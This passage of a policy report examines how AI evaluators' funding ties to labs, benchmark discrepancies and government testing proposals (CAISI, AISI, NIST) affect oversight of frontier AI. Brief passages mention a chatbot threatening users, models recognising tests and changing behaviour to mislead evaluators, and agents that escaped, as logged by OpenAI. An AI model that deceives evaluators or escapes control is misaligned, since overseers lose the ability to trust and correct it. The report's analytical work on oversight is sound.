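|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it | Refuses them from frontier lab employees | Free use of models |
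| Epoch AI | Accepts it for paid work | No rule on its funders page | Owns some AI and chip shares |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher | Refuses it from frontier developers | Refuses them | – |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | – | No published policy | – |

METR became stricter about which donations it accepted as the sums grew. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes described an earlier rule that allowed donations from lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of METR's funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with on major risk decisions, and that it was usually stricter in practice. By December, METR's *Why donate?* ruled out any donation "by or at the direction of" a frontier lab's employees.

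Refusing this money makes it harder for METR to hire. Barnes wrote that METR's growth depended on hiring, which depended partly on raising enough money to compete with AI companies' pay. If Anthropic's staff give billions to AI safety, METR's rivals can use the money to hire people METR wants. METR has found other donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and AISI, and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. But it still uses a significant amount of free computing from the labs, which they could stop providing.

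Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before it takes on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it aims to charge at least as much as an industry consultant would. In *What is Epoch?*, it admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath had reduced confidence in OpenAI's scores, and it has since promised to disclose sponsors promptly.

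Anthropic recommends in its policy that outside reviewers of AI companies' safety claims have no financial interest in the company they review, but Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. Those non-profits may lose credibility as reviewers if they accept the money, yet they may struggle to grow enough to do the work without it.

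### The case that lab money causes bias

Donors can shape a field by choosing whom to fund, without asking anyone to change a finding. Suppose Anthropic's staff sincerely prefer to fund evaluators whose tests feed into the company's safety policy over campaigners who want the company to stop. The evaluators will grow while the campaigners stay small, and after some years most of the available experts will hold views that Anthropic finds acceptable. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that they "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is".

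Donors and evaluators may also share assumptions from the start. Many come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good per dollar. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of its conferences in early 2026, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. Transformer warns that billions of dollars from employees like these would make one outlook even more dominant among the groups that monitor labs.

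Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, is a severe critic of effective altruism, but he likes the idea of Anthropic's staff paying to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. This is a good argument for having them choose which problems to fund, since outsiders often learn of a risk late. It is weaker when the problem is the company itself, and Wenar also warned that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

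Without donations, more evaluators would have to sell their services to the labs. A donor's pledge to charity also doesn't determine what an evaluator finds. How much influence a donor has depends partly on the terms. A donor who decides each year whether to renew a grant has much more influence over the recipient than one who gives five years' money at once. A group with many donors can also cope with losing one more easily than a group that gets almost all its money from a single foundation.

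The clearest evidence that dependence on labs has softened a published assessment comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR says that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It let them drop out without public notice, objected only to redactions that seemed especially important, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. The companies had no right to block the report. METR takes no money from labs and was protecting its access, so rules about donations can't prevent this kind of caution.

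There is much less evidence about donations. There is no public case of a donor with lab wealth getting an evaluator to change a finding. Most of the new wealth held by Anthropic's employees has not had time to affect anyone, because many of them can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Evaluators have also published results unfavorable to Anthropic. Epoch AI questioned part of the company's claims about Mythos Preview, even though it depends on funding from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic.

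These reports show that some evaluators can criticise a company despite such ties, but they don't show that every kind of critic has a fair chance of funding. Holly Elmore, who heads the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests. The foundation might instead have refused because it thought the campaign would not work. To tell which, an outsider would need to compare rejected and accepted applications and the reasons for each decision, but funders seldom publish the rejections.

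## How dependence on labs shapes the evidence used in policy

Labs can shape what officials believe about AI without publishing anything false. No one can cite a fact about AI in a law or a grant decision until someone has chosen to investigate, publish and explain it. Labs make many of these choices themselves and influence others through the money and computing power they give researchers.

Relying on labs for information can lead officials to underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to play down how people could misuse its model, but it also has a reason to exaggerate the model's abilities to customers and investors. Officials who believe the exaggeration may buy a product that doesn't work, or write rules against an ability that no model has yet.

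### Which questions get asked

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, grant-makers and think-tank experts in America and Europe, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of company influence in 15 interviews, more than any other channel. Interviewees described companies holding workshops on which risks matter, or offering their own voluntary safety policies as a template for regulation. One researcher complained that the attention given to text and image generators means police, military and surveillance uses are ignored.

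The interviewers had shown people a list of possible channels, so the counts reflect which ones informed outsiders worry about, not how often each one works. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest because of industry influence, so influence alone doesn't count as capture. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured in early 2024. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* summarises a harsher study, in which researchers accuse large AI companies of undermining regulation through lobbying and retaliation against critics. Both views could be right, because companies can try to capture policy and fail.

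Some questions get little attention because they are hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to say prejudiced things and confirm this with a simple test. But *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that such models still associate different groups with different ideas in subtly biased ways. It also cites a review of harmlessness benchmarks that found many mainly tracked a model's general ability. A lab could therefore report progress on such a benchmark when its model had become more capable but no safer.

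Foreign policy is a more extreme case. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI for work such as negotiation, sanctions or crisis response, although governments are already exploring these uses. The screening relied mostly on titles and abstracts, and it couldn't include classified tests. Labs are only partly responsible for the gap. They have commercial reasons not to disclose failures, but foreign ministries are secretive too, and advice on a negotiation is hard to score when the other side hides what it wants.

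### Which results officials can see

Frontier labs choose which results go into their system cards, and the smaller companies that sell AI to local government have even more freedom. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, created the form to help buyers judge whether a system is safe and suits their needs. The researchers scored 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people at vendors and ten in government.

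Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks for this. But 22 gave little or no relevant information about training data, and 21 gave no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which means little unless buyers know what the questions were.

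Here the error is probably to overstate ability. The coalition puts completed forms in a searchable public registry, so vendors treat them as advertising. Asked about performance, one vendor cited a 70 to 90 per cent cut in the time it takes to write a report, which doesn't measure whether the reports are right. Some buyers don't ask for more. A finance specialist at a small city told the researchers that it mattered how a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

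The vendors interviewed had at most 200 employees and publish far fewer test results than frontier labs. A small vendor may also leave an answer blank because it never ran the test. Some vendors passed responsibility to the third parties whose technology they used. A city may therefore depend on a vendor that itself depends on a larger developer, and neither the city nor the vendor can see how the underlying model was trained.

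### When results arrive

Congress called few witnesses to testify about AI until the public had begun using it. Stanford HAI counts five witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 (the first full year after ChatGPT's launch) and 102 in 2025.

Late information tends to make officials underestimate risk, because they can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about, as happened with the Australian Medicare breach. Early information can make them overestimate it, because a lab announces its best scores at launch, when attention is greatest, and outside checks come later. The outside check of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath came four months after the announcement.

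Much of the research that reaches regulators is also very new. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Preprints, which are papers shared before peer review, made up 42 per cent of the citations to research. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 44 per cent later passed review, though recent ones had had little time to do so. Regulators would miss much of the latest work if they ignored preprints, but to use them they have to judge the research without the help of reviewers.

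Companies relied on preprints about as much as other commenters did. But when commenters cited their own research, preprints made up 64 per cent of businesses' citations and 39 per cent of universities'. Tran and colleagues treat this difference as a lead for further study because it is based on only 117 business citations.

### Who explains the evidence

Legislators have limited time to read technical papers, so they learn a good deal from witnesses. Stanford HAI gives each group's share for every two-year Congress since 2017:

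| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (2025 only) | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses in the latest Congress, but "other", which includes civil society and non-profits, is slightly larger. Applied to the 102 witnesses of 2025, its percentages give about 38 from industry, 15 from academia and 10 from government. Government's share fell even more than academia's. This could matter a good deal, because government employees are the witnesses most likely to have tested a model without working for its maker.

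These figures are weak evidence that frontier labs dominate hearings. "Industry" covers every kind of company, including those that buy AI or compete with the labs, and the early shares are probably based on few witnesses. The counts also don't record what witnesses said, and an industry witness may warn of a danger. Some academic witnesses may have lab funding.

In the written comments they studied, Tran and colleagues found little sign of the "information capture" that some scholars fear, in which companies submit more technical material than regulators can handle. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times. Information overload came up in only one of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, so two quite different studies suggest that it isn't the main problem.

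But dependence on labs might also produce a low citation count. A company that knows something from its own unpublished tests has no source to cite, so it can only assert it. Tran and colleagues measured how many sources commenters gave, not whether their claims were true or whether regulators believed them. They also left out PDFs shorter than two pages, and private meetings leave no comment to analyse. Formal comments may also matter less than they seem to. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

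Companies may have more influence when they explain technical matters in person. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. A company's opponents can have a good case and still lose because only the company has the numbers. Status also came up in seven interviews. Interviewees thought officials defer to executives because the executives seem to understand the technology, and sometimes because the officials enjoy being close to a famous executive.

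### Lobbying as help for allies

Companies can also change policy without changing anyone's mind. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, argues that lobbyists do this by helping legislators who already agree with them. A legislator's staff must divide limited hours among many issues. A lobbyist who brings research, draft text and news of what other members want saves the staff time on one issue, so the legislator can get more done on it. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with allies, which seems wasteful if lobbying is meant to persuade people or buy votes.

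Hall and Deardorff compare lobbyists' help to a matching grant because it is worth most to legislators who are already doing some of the work. Suppose one office spends 25 staff hours a week on a bill that a lab likes, and another spends two. If the lab's lobbyists match every hour with one of their own, the first office gets 25 extra hours of work on the bill and the second gets two. An office that opposes the bill would put in no hours for it, and might use the lab's research against it. The lab therefore gains most by helping legislators who already support the bill.

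A good deal of what happens in AI policy fits this account. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already sincerely hold views that suit them, and don't need to pay anyone to change their mind. Interviewees also described companies funding technical posts in government, which directly subsidises labour. Tran and colleagues found that, in comments of equal length, trade associations cited 3.3 times as many legal sources as individual businesses. An office could use this kind of legal research when drafting a bill.

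Other groups can offer the same help, but less of it. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. If Hall and Deardorff are right, legislators who want light regulation will tend to have better-prepared bills and quicker answers than those who want strict rules, even if every fact the lobbyists supply is true.

Hall and Deardorff's theory fits less well where legislators have not made up their minds, because it mostly takes their goals as given and treats lobbying to change them as relatively uncommon. AI is newer than most issues, and many legislators probably have no settled view of it. The agenda-setting that interviewees worried about works by changing what legislators want. The former staffer also said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation.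 Those offices might be biased, or they might have learned that some proposals wouldn't work. We can't tell which without knowing whether the proposals were good.

Accepting the subsidy is also riskier for legislators when the subject is AI. A legislator's office can usually check the figures it gets for a farm bill against public statistics, but it can't check a lab's unpublished estimate of what its next model will do. A sympathetic legislator may therefore repeat a mistake in good faith.

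### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Disagreements about AI regulation are often about how much evidence it needs. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, and argued that rules must rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Soon after the veto, 17 academics called for a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments.

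Casper and colleagues object to a high standard of evidence because, if a government needs proof of harm before it can act, a company can delay regulation by not disclosing the records that would supply that proof. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers and regulators could learn little from it.

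To solve this, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with its systems, from process rules, which govern how the developer works, for instance by making it register a model or report an incident. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, including third-party risk assessments and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025, and Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added several.

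Process rules could still lead labs to run fewer tests, as Mulani and Whittlestone warned. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers already advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. The researchers want courts to be able to compare a company's safety records with its competitors', so that a company with thin records would look careless. This could work where several labs run similar tests, but it would help less with a risk that all of them had ignored.

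Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the cost of registration negligible. A large lab may be able to fill in a form in an afternoon, but independent assessments cost much more, and government has to employ people who can understand the results. Their comparison of process rules with bans is more convincing, because bans do far more harm if they turn out to be mistaken.

They also criticise the 17 academics for not disclosing industry ties. Five of the academics, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had business affiliations that their article left out. The academics later added a note that some had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Readers needed to know about these ties, though the ties don't make the argument wrong.

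The two sides have since moved closer. All 17 academics joined three others to write *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which argues that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. They want governments to speed up research that could settle expert disagreements about risks, a position close to the case for process rules. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether governments should ever impose substantive limits before the evidence arrives.

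*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry turn to the dominant companies for expertise and may end up with rules that suit those companies. This is a good reason for care, but governments that merely wait will still need the companies' expertise later. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether AI companies are the main threat to a central regulator's independence. It argues that large technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, while doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would have reasons to press the regulator to protect them from AI. The interviews by Wei and colleagues partly support this, since only three touched on companies using regulation to affect competition, and most interviewees feared that industry would get rules that were too weak.

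The temporary ban on Fable showed that officials can act quickly on evidence from a single company. Requiring more evidence would have guarded against a mistaken ban, but it would also have prolonged exposure if the flaw had been serious.

### The California Report's tobacco and energy cases

In the month of his veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders to study how the state should govern AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared the following June. It counts well-grounded predictions as evidence, on the grounds that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. It recommends "trust but verify", using companies' expertise while having others check the companies' claims.

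The California Report had to rely heavily on companies' own documents to show that risks had grown since the veto, and in this case that dependence made the evidence more alarming. OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks.

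The paper supports its advice with examples from history. Tobacco companies drowned out independent research linking cigarettes to lung cancer, and weak federal rules overrode stronger state ones. Energy companies had internal simulations that predicted harm from climate change, and according to the paper, independent assessment could have given policymakers the evidence to act on. The paper says it is not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

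Parts of the tobacco case fit AI well. AI companies fund much of the research on their own products, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Casper and colleagues print recent calls for evidence on AI next to similar statements made about tobacco in 1965 and climate change in 1990, and invite readers to guess which is which. The statements sound alike, but a demand for better evidence can be an excuse in one case and justified in another, and we can only tell which by examining the existing evidence.

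The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while AI labs often publish warnings about theirs, sometimes in terms that also advertise how powerful it is. Officials reading a system card therefore have to watch for exaggeration as well as hidden harm, which was the main concern with tobacco companies' research.

Researchers could study smoking without tobacco companies' help or permission by comparing death rates among smokers and non-smokers. Outsiders can study the public's use of AI in a similar way, but they can't study an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. The history of tobacco shows that an industry can delay action even when independent evidence exists, but it is less useful for deciding what to do when outsiders can't collect the evidence.

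The energy case is closer, because it concerns forecasts of harm that had not yet happened. But climate scientists outside the companies could build their own models, using physics and weather records open to everyone. The companies also had a fairly definite forecast to hide. AI developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, so forcing them to reveal their forecasts would help less. Independent checks would still be useful, but unlike the climate scientists, the checkers would need access to the developers' models and internal records.

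The choice of cases is also a problem. Tobacco and fossil fuels are famous because the warnings about them were right, and the California Report's more positive examples (pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts) are cases in which regulation worked. Learning how often early warnings deserve action would also require studying technologies whose feared harms never occurred, and what precautions against those harms cost.

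### Telling dependence from distortion

Officials can get accurate information from a lab even when they depend on it. To show that a lab's evidence is distorted, someone has to compare it with something else, such as an outside test of the same model, the lab's internal records, or what happens when people use the product.

Courts in several American states have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker kept the method secret, but researchers could still measure its accuracy. Rost (2026) recounts in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that they found it only slightly more accurate than untrained volunteers, and that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Rost thinks frontier models pose a different kind of problem, because a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour can mislead even people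 with full access to its weights and training logs. This may be too pessimistic, given how much METR learned from OpenAI's logs of its escaped agents.

For frontier models, there have been few direct comparisons between developers' results and later ones. The best-documented concern ability and progress:

| Subject | Developer's result | Later or outside result | Why they might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
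| OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath | More than 25% | About 10% (Epoch AI) | Different version, computing power and problems |
| Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | 2nd place | 32nd place | The public got a different version |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Below Opus 4.6 (CAISI) | CAISI used a private test |
| Acceleration of Anthropic's progress | 1.7 times | 1.9 times (METR) | METR had scores from newer models |

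In the first three rows, the developer's result was more flattering, which is consistent with the worry about exaggerated ability. The two tests differed in each case, so these gaps don't prove dishonesty. In the last row the figures agree closely, but METR got its data from Anthropic, so the agreement is better evidence about Anthropic's analysis than about the data.

Four cases can't show how often developers are wrong, because people write about results that conflict and rarely about those that match. The table leaves out, for example, the two Z.ai scores that CAISI reproduced. Outsiders also can't make these comparisons for models they can't access, where distortion would be hardest to detect.

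When an outside evaluator scores a model lower than its developer did, that is weak evidence that the developer exaggerated, because the evaluator may just have been worse at getting the model to perform. CAISI's result is stronger than most because reproducing Z.ai's scores made a faulty set-up less likely. A higher outside score is much harder to dismiss. If a lab reports that its model can't do something dangerous and an outsider gets the model to do it without cheating, the lab was wrong. The lab was also wrong if it reports that a safeguard holds and an outsider gets past it. AISI did find gaps in labs' safeguards, but the labs' published claims are often too vague to tell whether they had understated those gaps.

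## Proposals to build testing capacity inside government

Few outsiders can compare a lab's results with their own, partly because few public bodies can afford the staff. Several proposals would give governments more money, people, computing power, tests or legal authority. The table sorts the main ones by whether they would make governments less dependent on labs for private information, skill or permission to test. Most were written before the American centre was renamed CAISSI, so they call it CAISI.

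| Proposal | What it supplies | Latest known status | Reduces dependence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, a House bill to write CAISI into law | $20m a year and up to 15 better-paid experts | Through committee in June 2026, no floor vote by mid-September | Skill |
| $100m a year for CAISI | Money and higher pay | Amendment withdrawn; also in a draft bill its authors have split up | Skill |
| Moving CAISI out of NIST | Seniority, perhaps secure computing | Optional study in H.R. 9363 | None directly |
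| Extra £120m for AISI | Money | Announced in October 2026 | Skill |
| Defence research centres as assessors | Cleared staff and secure buildings | Think-tank proposal, October 2026 | Skill |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Fees, and a neutral choice of auditor | Think-tank proposal, September 2026 | Skill, partly permission |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Tests on unpublished data | Running since July 2026 with three tests | Private facts (test scores) |
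| American AI Security Act | Compulsory access for the NSA | In committee since November 2026 | Permission and private facts |

### The bill to write CAISI into law

No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can shrink or close it. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, to establish it in law. The House science committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

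The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. That is double CAISI's appropriation, but only a third more than the roughly $15 million that Transformer says CAISI has this year, including its loan. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, and the law would expire after five years.

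CAISI could pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice-president's statutory salary, a little under $300,000, which is about 50% more than the top salary in its recent job advertisement. The director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. This access might help CAISI more than the higher pay, after a year in which other officials made the important decisions.

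The bill gives CAISI no power over labs. Testing stays voluntary, and the director may publish results but doesn't have to. CAISI could not publish what a company tells it without the company's consent, and no federal or state body could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This should make labs more willing to share, but it also means California could not act on a danger CAISI had learned about from a lab's files. It is less clear whether the rule covers what CAISI discovers by testing a model the lab supplied.

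Obernolte also offered amendments to raise the budget to $100 million and let CAISI hire as many experts as it needs, but withdrew both, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*. FedScoop reports that he explained withdrawing the budget amendment by saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. Transformer's sources attribute the withdrawal to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase.

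The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June, would also give CAISI the larger sum, $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Most Democrats opposed the draft's override of state laws on how developers build AI models, and it was later split into 11 bills. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those that cleared the science committee had reached the House floor, and that Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December.

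A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A unanimous committee vote suggests that CAISI's supporters could try again with either party in charge, though a $20 million bill is easy for members to support.

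### How many testers the money buys

If CAISI spent its whole budget on technical staff, and each employee cost $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for about 33 people, $20 million for about 67 and $100 million for about 333.

Testers also need computers and, for classified work, secure buildings and networks. IFP estimated that computing for a fully equipped CAISI would cost 8 per cent as much as staff and overheads. A Federation of American Scientists plan for classified testing implies a much larger share for non-staff costs. It calls for 38 to 58 people and a budget of $20 million to $50 million a year once running. If each person cost $300,000, staff would cost $11.4 million to $17.4 million, leaving 43 to 65 per cent of the budget for everything else.

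| Annual budget | Staff only | Computing adds 8% to staff costs | 43% goes on other things | 65% goes on other things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 33 | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| $20m | 67 | 62 | 38 | 23 |
| $100m | 333 | 309 | 190 | 117 |

The Federation calls its staffing estimate hypothetical, so the last two columns are only a rough guide. Only about half of the staff in the estimate would run evaluations, while the rest would build secure systems and write reports. On those proportions, $20 million would pay for 12 to 20 testers. The Federation thinks 20 to 30 testers could complete 15 to 30 evaluations a year. Epoch AI's list for 2025 includes 38 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many of those would not need a government test, but CAISI would have to choose carefully which ones to test.

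### Moving CAISI out of NIST

H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary study whether to move CAISI elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce's duty to promote business can conflict with finding faults in American products. Transformer doesn't expect a move soon.

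The Department of Energy could offer the most practical help, since it has supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the department's nuclear security agency already tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Labs depend on the government for tests like these. But CAISI can already work with the department's laboratories, and moving CAISI into the department would not give it a right to test anything. The move would probably also disrupt its small team for months.

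### Britain's £120 million for AISI

The British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI on 24 October, along with £100 million for a separate laboratory to detect biological threats. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no period for the AISI funding. If the government spread it evenly over three years, AISI's annual budget would rise from about £66 million to about £106 million.

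AISI already has skilled staff, so the money will probably buy more tests rather than new kinds of insight into labs. More money would not have prevented the loss of access in September, which apparently had more to do with Washington than with AISI's budget. But AISI could use some of the money to finish securing its test systems, which might make labs more willing to share their strongest models.

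### Defence research centres as assessors

Writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October, Mingyan Liu proposed giving the testing to federally funded research and development centres, so that the National Security Agency (NSA) would not be the only judge of models against a standard it helped to set. Universities or non-profits run these centres for the government, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for income, and they already have secure buildings and staff with clearances.

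The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reprints the plan in full. Under the plan, the security agencies would write the classified tests. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign a centre, and the developer would give it access directly. The centre would run the tests on an isolated network and keep complete logs. For each standard, it would report the model as exceeding the threshold, not exceeding it, or undetermined. The NSA's director would then decide. Federal agencies already buy cloud services in a similar way, with outside assessors checking security and officials deciding whether to accept the risk.

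Allowing an "undetermined" result is valuable because a failed test often proves little about what a model can do. The plan would also use under 1 per cent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from such centres. But its first year would cost $30 million to $75 million, more than H.R. 9363 would give CAISI.

The proposed assessors would not be fully independent, because the Defense Department sponsors the centres and also contains the NSA. Liu accepts this but thinks the arrangement is better than having the NSA check its own standard. Developers could still refuse to take part. Because the centres' reports would be classified, funders and most legislators would learn nothing from them.

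The centres may also lack the right skills. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* points out that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defence uses of AI rather than comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. It proposes a new centre at the Commerce Department, which could pay more than the civil service does. It says the institute has 700 staff and a $130 million budget, or about $186,000 per person for all costs. By comparison, $300,000 looks generous for ordinary staff, but not for people a frontier lab wants to hire.

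### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

Labs choose the outside firms that assess them, so a firm that reports an embarrassing fault may not get the next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This would go further than the rules for company accounts, where accredited auditors work under public oversight but the company still chooses its own.

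Most skilled testers would work for private firms, but government would at least learn which firms do good work. (The draft Great American AI Act also includes licences for private auditors.) The plan's weak point is that joining is voluntary, so a lab that expects a bad audit can stay out, and the fees depend on companies joining. The plan would work better if customers or insurers demanded an audit from an assigned firm.

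The Federation wants private auditors to do the testing, partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would still be a federal body, and a president might try to influence whom it accredits.

### Tests as a public good

More testers will not help much if their tests are out of date. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use a simple economic model to explain why good tests are scarce. In the model, a published score has three parts:

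score = true quality + bias + (random noise ÷ B)

B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions separate the best models from one another. If B halves, the noise doubles. For example, a score that chance typically moves by 3 points would then move by 6, and an official could learn very little from a 5-point lead. A question adds to B only if it is near the limit of what the best models can answer and developers have not been able to train on it. As models improve, test makers need harder questions, which cost more and which fewer experts can write.

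Private test makers pay the full cost of this work but capture only part of the benefit, because everyone who relies on the scores gains. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending, a maker who captures half of it will spend a quarter of what would be best for society, and one who captures a fifth will spend a twenty-fifth. This is the standard argument for public funding of a public good. Esposito and Zhang want continuing public or quasi-public investment, with independent governance. They would keep the questions secret, because publishing them ruins the test, but publish the procedures so that outsiders can judge it.

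The model shows why private test makers would spend too little, but not that governments would spend well. The size of the shortfall is also hard to know because it depends on how much of the benefit test makers capture. Foundations already fill part of the gap by paying for benchmarks such as Cybench. Labs also have good reasons to build hard tests for their own use, but outsiders don't benefit if the labs keep the results private.

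In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which follows much of this advice on a small scale. Organisations supply unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests itself, so developers can't train on the questions. It then publishes each model's score with a measure of uncertainty. Officials can use these scores without relying on a company's assurance that its training data didn't contain the answers.

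The programme began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from a single model. NIST wants to expand it to hundreds of tests. For now, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn against expecting a model to do equally well on other tasks. None of the first three tasks measures a dangerous ability, so the results will be more useful to an agency buying software than to one worried about biological weapons. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can choose not to enter.

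### Why OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI

OpenAI published its plan for federal oversight, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day President Trump signed the executive order. The company asks Congress to write CAISI into law, fund it properly, give it flexible hiring rules and secure its access to classified computing. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and their own responses. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release the model without penalty.

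The public-interest case for this plan is good. As OpenAI points out, the government has intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. The plan would also impose real burdens on OpenAI, because it calls for compulsory testing and for regular outside assessments of powerful models that labs use only internally and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outsiders know very little about either subject, so the plan would make the government less dependent on labs for facts and permission as well as skill.

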